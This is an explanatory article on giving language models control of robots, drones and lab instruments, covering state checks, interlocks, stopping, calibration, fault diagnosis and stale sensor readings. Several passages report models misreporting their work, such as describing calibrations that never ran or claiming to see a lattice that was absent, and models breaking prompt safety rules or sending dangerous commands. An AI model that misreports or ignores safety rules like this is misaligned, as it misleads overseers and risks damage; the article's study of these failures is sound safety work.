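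The battery also needs enough charge for the entire next action. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model choose actions for two robots at DFKI, a German AI research centre. In simulation, the model checked whether the farm robot had enough charge and whether it was docked, then undocked it and started the drive. But the model could react to a low battery only between actions. If the charge fell below the low-battery threshold early in a long drive, the robot kept moving away from its charger until the drive ended.

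Under VDA 5050, a robot sends an empty list of loads if it can sense its load and has none, and omits the field if it cannot determine its load. A harness that fills in missing fields with empty lists would report an unknown load as no load, and the model would have no way to detect the error.

Grippers are harder to check because many cannot sense whether they are holding anything. Lima and colleagues' prompt lists the grasp as something the model must keep track of itself, which works if the model made the grasp. A model that has just taken over has no record of any earlier grasp, so it needs a camera view of the gripper or a report from the previous operator before it opens the gripper, turns the wrist or moves fast.

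Several harnesses check the load in code. *MoMaStage* (2026) rejects a plan to pick something up with an occupied gripper, and the error message identifies the step and the gripper. *Representation Handoffs for OpenArm-Based Laboratory Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that checks what it holds before each skill and stops if the check fails. What the destination holds can matter as much as what the gripper holds. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a written rule against mixing a substance with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, into a check on what the receiving container already holds. The software blocks any transfer that would add hydrochloric acid to sodium hypochlorite.

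### Alarms, units and calibration

A device may still accept commands after raising an alarm. In VDA 5050, a robot with a "critical" error cannot continue its current order but can accept a new one, whereas a "fatal" error requires a person to intervene. Leaving the permitted corridor is one critical error, so a model that sends a new order without reading the errors could restart the robot while it is outside the corridor.

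The model also needs the state of the emergency stop and the *interlocks*, safeguards that block an action while a condition is unsafe, such as an open door. Without these readings, it may mistake a blocked command for its own error and try to get around the block. In one test by Lima and colleagues, a person pressed the emergency stop because the arm was about to hit a table. The harness reported the stop as an event, and the model worked out that the arm could not move and waited for the person to release the stop.

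A number without its unit is dangerous even when the device shows no alarms. Yang and colleagues give the example of centrifuges, some of which take a speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and others a force in multiples of gravity. For a rotor of radius *r* centimetres, the force is about 0.00001118 × *r* × rpm². With a 10-centimetre rotor, both kinds of centrifuge would accept "3000", but the one set in rpm would apply about 1,000 times gravity and the other 3,000 times.

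A model needs to identify the device's *coordinate frame*, the origin and axes from which the device measures, before it sends a distance. For example, VDA 5050 gives a robot's position in the site's coordinates but its velocity in the robot's own, so driving forward may take the robot in any direction on the map.

Calibration connects the device's numbers to physical quantities, and it can drift, so the model should check it before sending any command that contains a measured quantity. The model can read when the device was last calibrated, but measuring a known reference gives better evidence that the calibration still holds. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system for X-ray experiments at Argonne National Laboratory. The system calculated the distance from sample to detector using two different reference materials, and the results agreed to within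 0.03 millimetres. It also rejected two calibrations that implied physically impossible geometry.

### People, limits and stopping

A laser scanner or bumper can report that something has entered the protective field around a robot. Someone may still be in the room outside that field, so the model should also look through the cameras and, where possible, ask someone on site. *EvoPlan* (2026) checks a robot's route in code before each drive. If every available route passes too close to a person the robot has observed, it blocks the drive and reports the reason to the planner, which can then choose a different action.

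The software can do this only for people it has observed. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether models can move a body through rooms and up stairs, shows how this limitation can leave a gap in a checklist. Its verifier checks certain proposed movements against the current camera view, but it allows steps backward unchecked because the camera cannot see behind the body. When a real robot has people around it, the harness should refuse a backward step until the robot has turned to look.

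The permitted limits come from the device's factsheet, which gives its maximum speed and load, from the site, which may impose lower values, and from the task, which may be stricter still. *EAA* (2026), a system for operating materials-science instruments, checks motor positions inside each tool and returns an error so that the model can correct its request. But *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) warns that checking ranges is only the lowest layer of safety. A command well within a microscope's range can still ruin the sample, so the microscope also needs hardware interlocks, human approval for risky operations, and beam exposure limits suited to the particular specimen.

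Finally, the model must know how to stop the device before starting it. Cancelling a job may not be enough. Under VDA 5050, when fleet control cancels an order, the robot abandons only the running actions that allow cancellation and finishes the others. The right way to stop also depends on the machine. A drone has to hover or land, because it would fall if its motors were switched off.

A robot moving at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it halts. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that slows by 1 metre per second each second needs about 1.1 metres. If it has to wait five seconds for a model to order the stop, it travels another 7.5 metres first. The stop therefore has to run on the device or in the harness, and the model should confirm that this stop is available before sending any motion command.

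### Readings that looked right

Even with a complete set of readings, a model can misinterpret one of them. Berman and colleagues placed a real robot dog about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, with the dog facing away from it. The task was to find the table and walk to within a metre of it. When Grok 4.1 Fast had control, the dog was facing a glass door opposite the table. The model mistook the table's reflection for the table and sent the dog charging at the door, and the researchers stopped it before it did any damage. The camera image was accurate, but turning the robot around would have revealed a second, identical table, a strong hint that one was a reflection.

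The researchers had drawn a crosshair at the centre of the robot dog's camera image, and it worked well at first. In a hallway, Claude Opus 4.6 used it to notice that the robot was pointing too far right, and corrected the heading. The model then used the crosshair to judge whether the robot would clear the trash can that caught its leg. A crosshair shows where the camera points, but whether the robot fits past an obstacle also depends on how wide the robot is and how far away the obstacle is.

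*Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tested whether models could use a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split this into five tasks: reconstructing the office from video, locating the drone on the resulting map, navigating between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models. People had built a baseline with coding agents, and in its best runs Fable 5 matched or beat that baseline on every task except reconstruction, where the best score was only about 47% of the baseline.

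The researchers then gave Fable 5 the real drone. Errors in the map it had reconstructed compounded when it located the drone and planned a path, and it confidently flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Checking the position more often against the same map might not have helped, because the map was wrong. A direct measurement of the distance ahead could have revealed the error. The pickup check should therefore include the source of each reading, since two readings that rely on the same faulty map will tend to agree.

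### Why a compass helped more than extra pictures

Berman and colleagues ran eleven navigation tasks with a simulated robot dog, with 100 trials for each model and condition. A compass that added the robot's heading in degrees, as text, to each camera frame helped every configuration. This suggests that models in incidents like these may need a heading reading rather than better pictures.

Most visual aids did little. The crosshair had almost no effect on average, and a coloured depth overlay slightly hurt the stronger models. Replacing the forward view with a camera behind and above the robot helped some newer models, raising Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points out of 100 and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The cursor, which helped a lot on the arm tasks, gave the model a specific fact, as the compass did.

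*Self in Space* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 4,856 multiple-choice questions about videos from real drones. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 80.6% of the questions about the surroundings, but only 58.6% of those about the drone's own movements. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.7% and 58.6%. Models seem to be much better at describing what a camera sees than at working out how the camera is moving, which may be why heading matters so much.

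A harness should give the model the device's heading, speed and posture as labelled numbers whenever sensors measure them directly. It should also keep the images, because a compass alone would not have shown whether the robot dog could get past the trash can. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with another model's written descriptions, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse.

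### Leaving the checks to the model

The model controlling the DFKI robots had a good state report available but decided for itself when to use it. Lima and colleagues' software turned sensor data into short statements, such as which table an object was on or the arm's posture. They prompted the model to read this snapshot before acting and to refresh it afterwards. They also explained in the prompt that readings could go out of date and listed what the robot had to observe again, such as an object's position after the robot had moved.

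This worked well in one difficult case. The indoor robot had to carry a box containing a multimeter to another table, but it could not put things down on a table it had not inspected. Once it held the box, it could not inspect anything without tipping out the contents. The model had the robot inspect the destination table first and then fetch the box. Checking only the preconditions of the "pick up" command might not have produced that plan.

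On other runs, the model placed objects without checking for free space. In a longer task, it put the box on a table without looking again, which caused no problem because there was still plenty of room. It also checked for events irregularly, sometimes several times in a row, although the researchers had repeatedly changed the prompt to fix this. They eventually repeated important safety rules in several parts of the prompt, but the model still occasionally broke them. These were demonstrations without measured failure rates, and o3 is now an old model. But a newer model would have to be extremely consistent before it made sense to rely on a prompt alone to guarantee a check.

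Tripathi and colleagues tested four models on 50 scenarios designed to provoke an unsafe motor command. With the safety rules only in the prompt, the models sent dangerous commands in 15 of 200 trials. Nine were very large single moves and four went outside the permitted range. When code checked the limits, limit switches, move size, speed and duration before every command, no dangerous commands got through. The controller was simulated, and the zero is partly true by definition, since the code blocked exactly what the test counted as unsafe. Still, a 7.5% failure rate with rules only in the prompt is far too high for equipment that is expensive to repair.

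A more basic reason to involve the harness is that a model could report that the gripper is empty without having received a reading. Tripathi and colleagues saw models produce detailed reports of calibrations that had never run, in some cases after the connection had silently dropped the command. The harness should therefore accept an item on the pickup list only if a tool returned the reading.

### Enforcing the checks in software

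Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, distinguishes actions that succeed, fail cleanly or fail silently, which is useful for judging such checks. In a *clean failure*, the system refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the model finds out, as when an arm rejects an unreachable position. In a *silent failure*, the action has the wrong effect and nothing reports an error, as when an arm picks up the neighbouring vial and reports success.

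Althoubi tested commands and code edits on a computer rather than physical devices. A program checked the syntax of 9,930 commands, whether the requested software existed and whether it supported the chosen options. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it ignored the most ambiguous options, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many errors. Checking only the syntax and whether the software existed caught half the errors with no false alarms. Checking a command typically took 2.55 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model's turn takes.

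The results for code edits carry over to robots. An edit can identify its target by line number or by quoting the text to replace. When files had shifted by one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of them. Edits that quoted the text exactly never changed the wrong place, because the software refused them when it could not find a unique match. A command to close the gripper at certain coordinates resembles an edit by line number, since it will run even if someone has moved the vial. If the command also names the expected vial, the harness can check the label first and refuse the command if it doesn't match.

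Refusing doubtful actions leaves more work unfinished. Althoubi's strictest tool for edits made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed 51% of the altered single edits, compared with 98% for looser matching. A refused edit on a computer does little harm, but a physical device may be halfway through pouring a liquid when an action is refused, so the harness must also specify a safe state in which the device can wait.

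A check in code also covers only what its designers wrote down. Althoubi's framework checks whether an action can run as written, not whether it is a good idea. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) gives the example of a recipe for coating a mirror that can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. Still, the interlocks in that system apply equally to the model and to people using the control panels, so the model can't reach the device by a less protected route.

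A code check can only validate the action it receives, so the model must still identify the action the person wants. *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) compared two versions of an agent that guided people who were teaching an industrial arm. One relied on a prompt alone, and the other tracked the robot's state and validated each action in code. The second version usually did better, but not always. When the person gave invalid or badly ordered commands, it raised one small model's rate of choosing the right action from 57.1% to 89.3% but lowered another's from 85.7% to 64.3%.

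The harness and the model should each check what they are able to determine. When the model takes control, the harness should read the device's identity, mode, jobs, alarms, units and limits, pass them to the model in one labelled message, and refuse commands that conflict with them. The model should judge whether this is the right vial, whether the doorway is real and whether the plan makes sense. Both should check for people nearby and objects in the gripper, because sensors can settle some cases but others require interpretation.

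### When a check is worth its time

Reading everything before every command would be slow. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, *L* is the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a reading takes 5 seconds, about as long as Berman and colleagues' models needed for a text-only turn. The model assumes the gripper is empty, but there is a 2% chance that it isn't, and the wrong command would then mean a 3-hour repair. If the reading catches 90% of such errors, it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 10,800 seconds, or about 194 seconds, which is 39 times as long as the reading takes. Catching about 2.3% of the errors would be enough to save the 5 seconds the reading takes.

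The answer changes with the consequences. Tripathi and colleagues classify mistakes by whether they waste computing time, lose time on the instrument or damage equipment. With illustrative values for the two milder losses and the same probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Consequence of the error | Loss avoided | Average saving per check | Worth 5 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a calculation | 1 minute | 1 second | No |
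| Lose time on the instrument | 30 minutes | 32 seconds | Yes |
| Repair the device | 3 hours | 194 seconds | Yes |

False alarms also take time. If 7% of correct assumptions triggered an alarm and each alarm occupied a person for 10 minutes, false alarms would add an average of 41 seconds per check, and the gripper reading would still be worthwhile. If each alarm wasted an hour, the average would be 247 seconds, and the check would lose more time than it saved. It would then be better to improve the sensor or find a quicker way to resolve alarms. Checks that protect people should be compulsory in any case, since an injury is not comparable to a few hours of lost time.

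A second check saves less time than the first. In this example, the chance of an error falls from 2% to about 0.2% after one clean reading. A second, independent reading that also catches 90% of errors would then save about 20 seconds on average, which is still more than it takes. But repeating a reading that has already missed the problem may reveal almost nothing. Another frame from the same position would have shown Grok the same table in the same glass door.

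## Conditions that the interface does not report

When the model takes control, it has to infer any condition the device does not report, such as a jammed motor, from how the device behaves. It starts with several conditions that could explain what it observes and looks for a small action whose result would differ between them. It then takes the action, measures the result and revises how likely each condition is. The action should be easy to undo because it may be a mistake under one of those conditions.

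### A motor that may be jammed

Suppose a model takes over a positioning stage and puts the chance that its motor has jammed at 10%. It commands a move of 1 millimetre, and a camera shows almost no displacement. A jammed motor would give that result 95% of the time. A healthy one would give it 5% of the time, because a short move sometimes only takes up slack in the gears. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

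P(jammed | no movement) = P(no movement | jammed) × P(jammed) / P(no movement)

= 0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68.

One small test move has raised the probability of a jam from 10% to 68%. A second with the same result would raise it to about 98%, or higher if the first had already taken up the slack.

This calculation allows for only two conditions. Mabrok (2026), in *Open-World Law-to-Action*, designed a simulated robot that opens unfamiliar doors and drawers, and it always keeps open the possibility that something it has not seen is locking the part. For the motor, that could be a brake that the interface doesn't report. Splitting the original 10% between a jam and a brake gives:

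| Condition | Probability before the test | Chance of no movement | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 90% | 5% | 32% |
| Jammed | 6% | 95% | 41% |
| Held by an unreported brake | 4% | 95% | 27% |

The motor is now probably stuck, but a jam is still 1.5 times as likely as a brake, and repeating the move would never change that ratio. Mabrok proves more generally that touch alone cannot distinguish a jammed part from one locked by something unseen. Other evidence can help. When the simulated robot took a second look at the scene, it completed 329 of 366 tasks, up from 284.

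Reversing a test is sometimes enough to reveal a condition that the interface does not report. A robot that has only ever raised a drawer can't separate the drawer's weight from friction, since both resist the lift. Suppose raising the drawer takes 12 newtons, and lowering it slowly takes 8 newtons of support. The weight is the average, 10 newtons, and the friction is half the difference, 2 newtons. A robot that had never lowered the drawer would attribute all 12 newtons to friction and expect to have to push down with 12 newtons, when the drawer actually needs 8 newtons of support. The error would be 20 newtons, twice the weight, and the drawer would drop. Mabrok's robot avoids this by easing off until the drawer starts to sink, then letting it sink only a short way.

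One formal way to choose a test is by its *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the operator expects it to reduce uncertainty. The gain is zero if the operator expects the same result under every possible condition. Li and Chang (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a small language model to imitate a program that picks questions this way. The model learned to do so, but the skill didn't transfer to a kind of task it had not practised, which is a concern for a model that controls unfamiliar devices.

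Information gain also does not measure the damage a test can do. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), a coding agent for flying robots ran physical experiments after failed attempts. When its pushes kept rotating a carton, it compared six test pushes and worked out where to make contact. It could attempt lifts that might exceed the robot's capacity because the researchers reset the environment before the next attempt, but a model that briefly controls a real device gets no reset.

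### Gathering evidence before acting

Language models don't reliably gather evidence before acting. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening gives the right answer 85% of the time, and the penalty for opening the wrong door is 100 times the penalty for listening. GPT-4o opened a door on its first turn in all 40 episodes and succeeded in 32. Asking it to keep a written account of its beliefs changed nothing. When separate software calculated the probabilities and gave them to the model, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 episodes. On a larger task, the differences were too small to show which method was better.

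The model may have had the probabilities it needed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences generated by hidden states and could closely approximate the correct probabilities from the models' internal activity. Altering that activity changed the models' predictions. This suggests that a model can track a hidden state, at least for simple sequences, and that the weakness may be in deciding to test it.

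Newer models do better at diagnosis when they know which faults are possible. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults. After each wrong guess, the model chose a test action and a sensor to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best first-guess accuracy, 61.1%, and the better models usually needed only about one more turn. The models took an average of 1.53 turns to identify a broken heating element but 4.23 to identify mineral scale in the water circuit, because they had to work out that scale increases resistance to flow, which makes the shot of coffee smaller.

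Two of the faults, a broken element and a thermostat stuck off, leave the boiler cold. Another temperature reading can't distinguish them, but a voltage reading at the element can, because a working thermostat still supplies voltage to a broken element. Models often confused the two faults anyway, even though the simulation flagged each wrong diagnosis, which real devices rarely do.

### A microscope tip that nobody can see

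*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem on a real instrument. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, so close that electrons cross the gap, and uses the current to map individual atoms. The image depends on how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged, but no sensor shows their arrangement. A tip with two points makes each feature appear twice, which can look like a real pair of features. Streaks can come from an unstable tip or from debris on the sample.

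Operators have to *condition* the tip before they can measure anything, and this can take an expert hours. They apply a voltage pulse or repeatedly press the tip into the surface in a controlled way. Either can sharpen the tip, blunt it or leave a clump of atoms on it, and the operator can't know in advance which will happen.

Cheng and colleagues gave language models this job on a microscope with tungsten tips and an iron telluride crystal, cooled to 4.5 degrees above absolute zero. Their harness, Quailbot, provides four instrument tools:

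- Get reads a parameter.
- Set writes a value.
- Ramp moves a parameter in steps from one value to another.
- Act runs a named action.

The last three can change the instrument's state. The human operator lists the permitted calls in a file and links each one to the measurements that should follow it. When the model makes a state-changing call, the harness checks it against the file, runs it, takes the linked measurements and returns them to the model before it chooses its next action. If a measurement fails, the log records the failure. The harness takes these measurements even if the model doesn't request them, whereas the DFKI robots relied on their model to check, which it did only irregularly.

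A person had taught the agent the procedures for using the microscope, at first approving each action, and the agent saved what it learned in a memory that eventually held 40 entries. An operator later still had to correct it for setting the strength of a shake with Ramp, which changed the strength gradually and made each shake far longer than the agent had planned. A model that controls the microscope for only a few commands would have none of this training unless someone gave it the memory.

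### Two successful runs

Two runs then succeeded with no human help after the launch prompt. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol started with a tip that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. It chose a gentler shake than the one it had learned, setting the gain to a tenth of the usual value. When a half-finished scan showed a bump rising toward the tip, the model withdrew the tip. Later it found a triangular piece of debris where it had expected a clean area, so it lengthened its next move by half, to 3,000 motor steps.

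After 70.8 minutes, the model delivered an image showing the atomic lattice. The researchers' score for how strongly the lattice stood out from the background rose from 20.7 to 295.4. A human expert checked the final image, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own report.

In the second run, Claude Opus 5 worked with a different tip and a damaged instrument. The *walker*, the motor that carries the tip between distant parts of the sample, had jammed, and the researchers disclosed this in the launch prompt. The model made four moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result of each. It succeeded in 116 minutes of operation, with a score of 79.5. The weaker GPT-5.4 mini faced the same jam and was told about it in the same prompt. It started with short moves, but went back to repeated moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps and failed.

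Opus 5 also applied two voltage pulses with the same settings, 5 volts for 1 millisecond. It fired each one 216 nanometres from the area it was imaging, then returned to that area to check the result. The first pulse turned the tip into a cluster with several points, and the second sharpened it.

The commands were the same, but the tip was not, because the first pulse had already changed it. The motor calculation above assumed that the test left the motor as it was. When an action can change the hidden state, Chattopadhayay and Halder's software first predicts the change and then applies the measurement:

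predicted(*s′*) = Σ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

new *b*(*s′*) ∝ Z(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × predicted(*s′*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability of condition *s* before the action, and the sum runs over all conditions *s*. T is the probability that action *a* turns condition *s* into *s′*, and Z is the probability of measurement *o* if the new condition is *s′*. For a pulse, T gives some probability to both good and bad tips, so the operator may know less about the tip after the pulse than before it. In that case, only a new image provides a sound basis for the next command.

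Cheng and colleagues conclude that a scripted sequence cannot do this job. That is true of a fixed list of commands, but earlier systems have conditioned tips automatically using trained image classifiers and feedback. A language model might add the ability to respond sensibly to conditions that nobody programmed for, which the researchers tested in other runs.

### Three problems the agents had not met before

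The researchers bent a tungsten tip and loaded it without telling the agent. The agent first reported that it could see the lattice, and the operator rejected the claim. After more conditioning, the tip was stable and the area was clean, but the lattice still didn't appear. The agent also saw current spikes of 3 nanoamperes, normally a sign that the tip is hitting the surface, but they occurred over smooth areas instead of over the debris. It noticed the contradiction and suggested that the tip had a persistent second point, but never that the tip was bent. It stopped after trying every procedure it had.

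With a fresh, straight tip, the agent ran into a different problem. It judged that the tip had improved, but every area it could reach was full of impurities. After 222 minutes it gave up and suggested replacing or mechanically reforming the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder 120 degrees by hand, exposing new surface. The software had no control for this, and nobody had taught the agent it was possible. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake and no pulses. Cheng and colleagues think the tip may have been nearly ready all along and the dirty surface the main obstacle, so the agent may have been wrong to blame the tip.

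The third problem was that when the walker first jammed, the agent didn't know. It noticed that something was wrong but guessed that the walker had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the glue that holds it, so it commanded longer moves. It recognised only later that its record contained the steps it had commanded, not the distance the tip had travelled.

The operator then disclosed the jam, raised the walker's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts and let the agent continue. The agent commanded three moves of 2,000 steps each in the same direction. Later analysis showed that these 6,000 steps had moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, or roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step. Even so, the agent eventually delivered a tip that passed the expert's check.

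### Could the agent have identified the bent tip?

The run shows that the agent could recognise a persistent problem and stop, but Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the bent tip could have been identified from the available measurements. If a bent tip and a tip with a second point that is hard to remove produce the same images and currents, the agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning over those readings. The human operator also took over and failed to resolve the full lattice. Because the operator already knew about the bend, this failure shows how hard the tip was to repair but leaves open whether anyone could have diagnosed the bend from the readings.

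An ordinary optical microscope shows the bend clearly, but the agent had no such view. Cheng and colleagues argue that instruments may need extra sensors and motors before an agent can do what people do by looking and touching.

Missing sensors may be only part of the explanation. In the bent-tip and walker cases, the agents blamed causes they had encountered during training, such as a second point, contamination or glue. An operator in effect assigns zero probability to a condition it has never considered, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise that probability. Mabrok's robot avoids this by giving every listed condition a minimum starting probability and always including an unseen cause. A harness could prompt a model to do the same, though a label such as "something else" doesn't indicate what to test.

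*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models propose the right cause of a measurement problem. An agent ran experiments on atomic defects in diamond that respond to magnetic fields. It set a microwave frequency from the lowest point in a scan, which left a small calibration error that affected later measurements. The agent recognised this only after a person advised it. The researchers then gave three GPT models the project's files as they stood at five earlier points and counted how often each model proposed the calibration error unprompted. The best result was 55 of 100 runs, by GPT-5.6 Sol on its second-highest reasoning setting. On its lowest setting, the same model proposed the error in 16 runs.

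More reasoning can also lead a model to explain things that aren't there. When the models judged whether a measurement contained a real signal, GPT-5.5's false positive rate rose from 14.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 53.2% at the highest. When the models had to calculate the expected signal first, the rate stayed at or below 3.7% for all three. An operator who works out what each condition predicts before looking at the result is less likely to invent an explanation to fit it. The third column of the motor table gives these predictions.

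### An X-ray motor and a lost microscope probe

Cheng and colleagues cite two agents that coped better with hidden conditions. One aligned a crystal at an X-ray facility of SLAC, a US national laboratory. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), the agent ran into an unexpected problem with a motor that orients samples, adjusted its approach and used what it had learned in later steps. Cheng and colleagues describe the problem as a motor offset, a difference between the motor's true and expected positions. This was probably easier to find than a bent tip, because the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on the crystal's orientation and so provides a check that doesn't rely on the motor. A constant offset can also be subtracted once it is measured.

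The other agent, described in *AIMS* (Qiu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) and built on Claude Opus 4.5, runs a microscope that maps how samples respond to microwaves at very low temperatures. Cooling shrinks the equipment and can displace the probe by hundreds of micrometres, so the operator no longer knows where it is. Small gold triangles printed on the chip all point toward the sample. The agent scans a small square, and software matches the image to a map of the triangles to estimate the probe's position, with an uncertainty. The agent then moves the probe and scans again.

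In one test, the probe started about 500 micrometres away and came within 150 micrometres of the centre in six scans. The third scan was poor, and the software gave a visibly wrong position estimate with a large uncertainty. The agent flagged the estimate as unreliable and correctly explained that the probe had pulled back after touching debris. It then had software reconstruct a sharper image, which put the estimate back in the right quarter of the map. The researchers also limited the distance between consecutive scans to 100 micrometres, so one bad estimate couldn't send the probe far off course. Navigation took about 4 hours, compared with about 10 for a person using scripts.

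This agent's designers had done much of the inference before the model took its first reading. They knew that the position would be uncertain, printed markers that revealed it, supplied a number for the uncertainty and suggested remedies in the prompt. The tunnelling microscope agents, by contrast, had to cope with faults that nobody had prepared them for.

### Commanded and actual movement

The walker jam is the clearest case of a difference that matters on every device, between the movement an agent requests and the movement that occurs. A log entry of 2,000 steps records what the agent requested. The controller's report that the command finished shows only that it sent the drive signal. Determining where the tip went requires a measurement that doesn't rely on counting commands.

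For the jammed walker, the agent already had that measurement. Cheng and colleagues worked out the 6.5 nanometres by finding the same defects in images from before and after the moves. A working walker should have brought a different patch of surface into view, so the repeated defects were strong evidence that the tip had hardly moved. The harness could run this comparison after every coarse move and return the measured displacement beside the commanded steps. If it had done so during the first jam, the agent might not have started with the theory about glue, because the tip could not have left the crystal without moving.

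When the measured position shows that a move fell short, the model should write down the displacement it expects from a short test move, then make that move. Sending a longer move instead assumes that the motor works and the original distance was too small. If the motor is sticking, it may break free partway through the longer move and carry the tip much further than intended. The model should also keep the measured position in its notes, or write that the position is unknown if it has no measurement.

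### When to stop and ask

A model should stop testing when none of its safe actions would distinguish between the conditions it hasn't ruled out. In the motor example, more test moves would never distinguish the jam from the brake, but a person standing beside the stage might see which it is. The model should also stop when the useful test can't be undone, or when the remedy is outside the interface. For example, the tunnelling microscope agent couldn't rotate the sample, and the researchers had disabled its control of the walker's voltage for safety.

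A model may not notice that it is guessing, so the harness can help decide when to call a person. McCabe and colleagues found that models took an average of 4.85 turns to find the fault when their first diagnoses varied a lot across repeated runs, and 2.46 when they varied little. The higher figure is about what guessing and crossing off wrong answers would take. A harness could ask for the diagnosis several times before any action and call a person if the answers disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because a model that has never considered a bent tip can give the same wrong answer every time.

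A model in brief control should ask for help early. The agent with the dirty sample worked for 222 minutes before it stopped, which is reasonable for an overnight experiment but far too long for an operator meant to send a few commands. The wording of the request also matters. That agent proposed replacing the tip, and a person who simply complied might have thrown away a good one. The agent would have been more helpful if it had reported that every reachable area was dirty, listed what it had tried, and given the tip as one possible cause.

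## How old a reading may be when the command arrives

A *stale reading* was true when the sensor took it but may no longer be true when the command arrives. A language model needs seconds to turn a reading into a command, and the device and the people around it can keep moving during that time. Whether this matters depends on how much time passes between the reading and the command's arrival, and on how fast the measured quantity can change.

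### From sensor to motor

Suppose a model is driving a wheeled base with a camera. Each image gets older at every step between its capture and the base's movement. The harness adds the image to the model's context and sends everything over the network. The model interprets the image, may reason for a while, and writes a command. The harness checks the command and passes it to the base's controller, and the wheels turn a moment later.

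*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* defines the *observation age* as this whole interval:

observation age = time the action takes effect − time the sensor captured the observation

The time of the reading and the time the command arrives must come from synchronised clocks. If the camera's clock is three seconds fast, every image will look three seconds newer than it is. When a model plans several moves from one image, the image is also older for each later move, because each move starts only after the previous one has finished.

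The model's turn is usually the longest step. Logs from Berman and colleagues give typical times, though the team didn't run a formal study of delays. The last column shows how far a base moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel during the turn.

| Type of turn | Typical time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no reasoning | 2–8 seconds | 1–4 metres |
| One or two images, no reasoning | 5–15 seconds | 2.5–7.5 metres |
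| High reasoning (Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7) | 15–60 seconds | 7.5–30 metres |
| Slowest high-reasoning turns | 60–180 seconds | 30–90 metres |

Newer models aren't obviously faster. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.7 seconds per decision when navigating streets, 18.56 seconds when commanding a robot directly, and 39.86 seconds when writing out movements for a humanoid.

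Keeping a legged robot balanced takes roughly 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without reasoning, Berman and colleagues' models sent 0.2 to 0.4 per second. A balance controller would send about 415 commands during one five-second model turn, so a controller on the robot has to handle balance.

### What a paused simulator hides

Many simulated tests pause while the model generates a command, as Berman and colleagues' balance tests did. Nothing moves during the pause, so the image is still current when the command arrives. These tests can run far slower than real time. In the Galbot Team's humanoid test, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra, or about 2.8 hours at 39.86 seconds per call.

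Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, measured what tests miss when they pause the simulation while a model decides. They had eight models control a robot on simulated city streets with pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signals and slippery patches. At each step, the model received camera images and chose a short move, a turn or a wait. Every model attempted the same 36 crowded routes twice, once with the simulation paused while it decided and once with the simulation running.

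| | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while the robot was acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The share of runs that reached the destination does not reveal the problem. About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still deciding. The robot finishes each action before the next decision, so these were mostly moving things hitting a stationary robot. Real pedestrians would probably walk around it more often, so 40 collisions per run is a poor forecast for a real street.

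Collisions during the robot's own actions are better evidence about stale readings, because the models chose those actions from images that were older by the time the robot moved. These collisions nearly doubled in the running world, even though the prompt there encouraged shorter moves and the models chose them.

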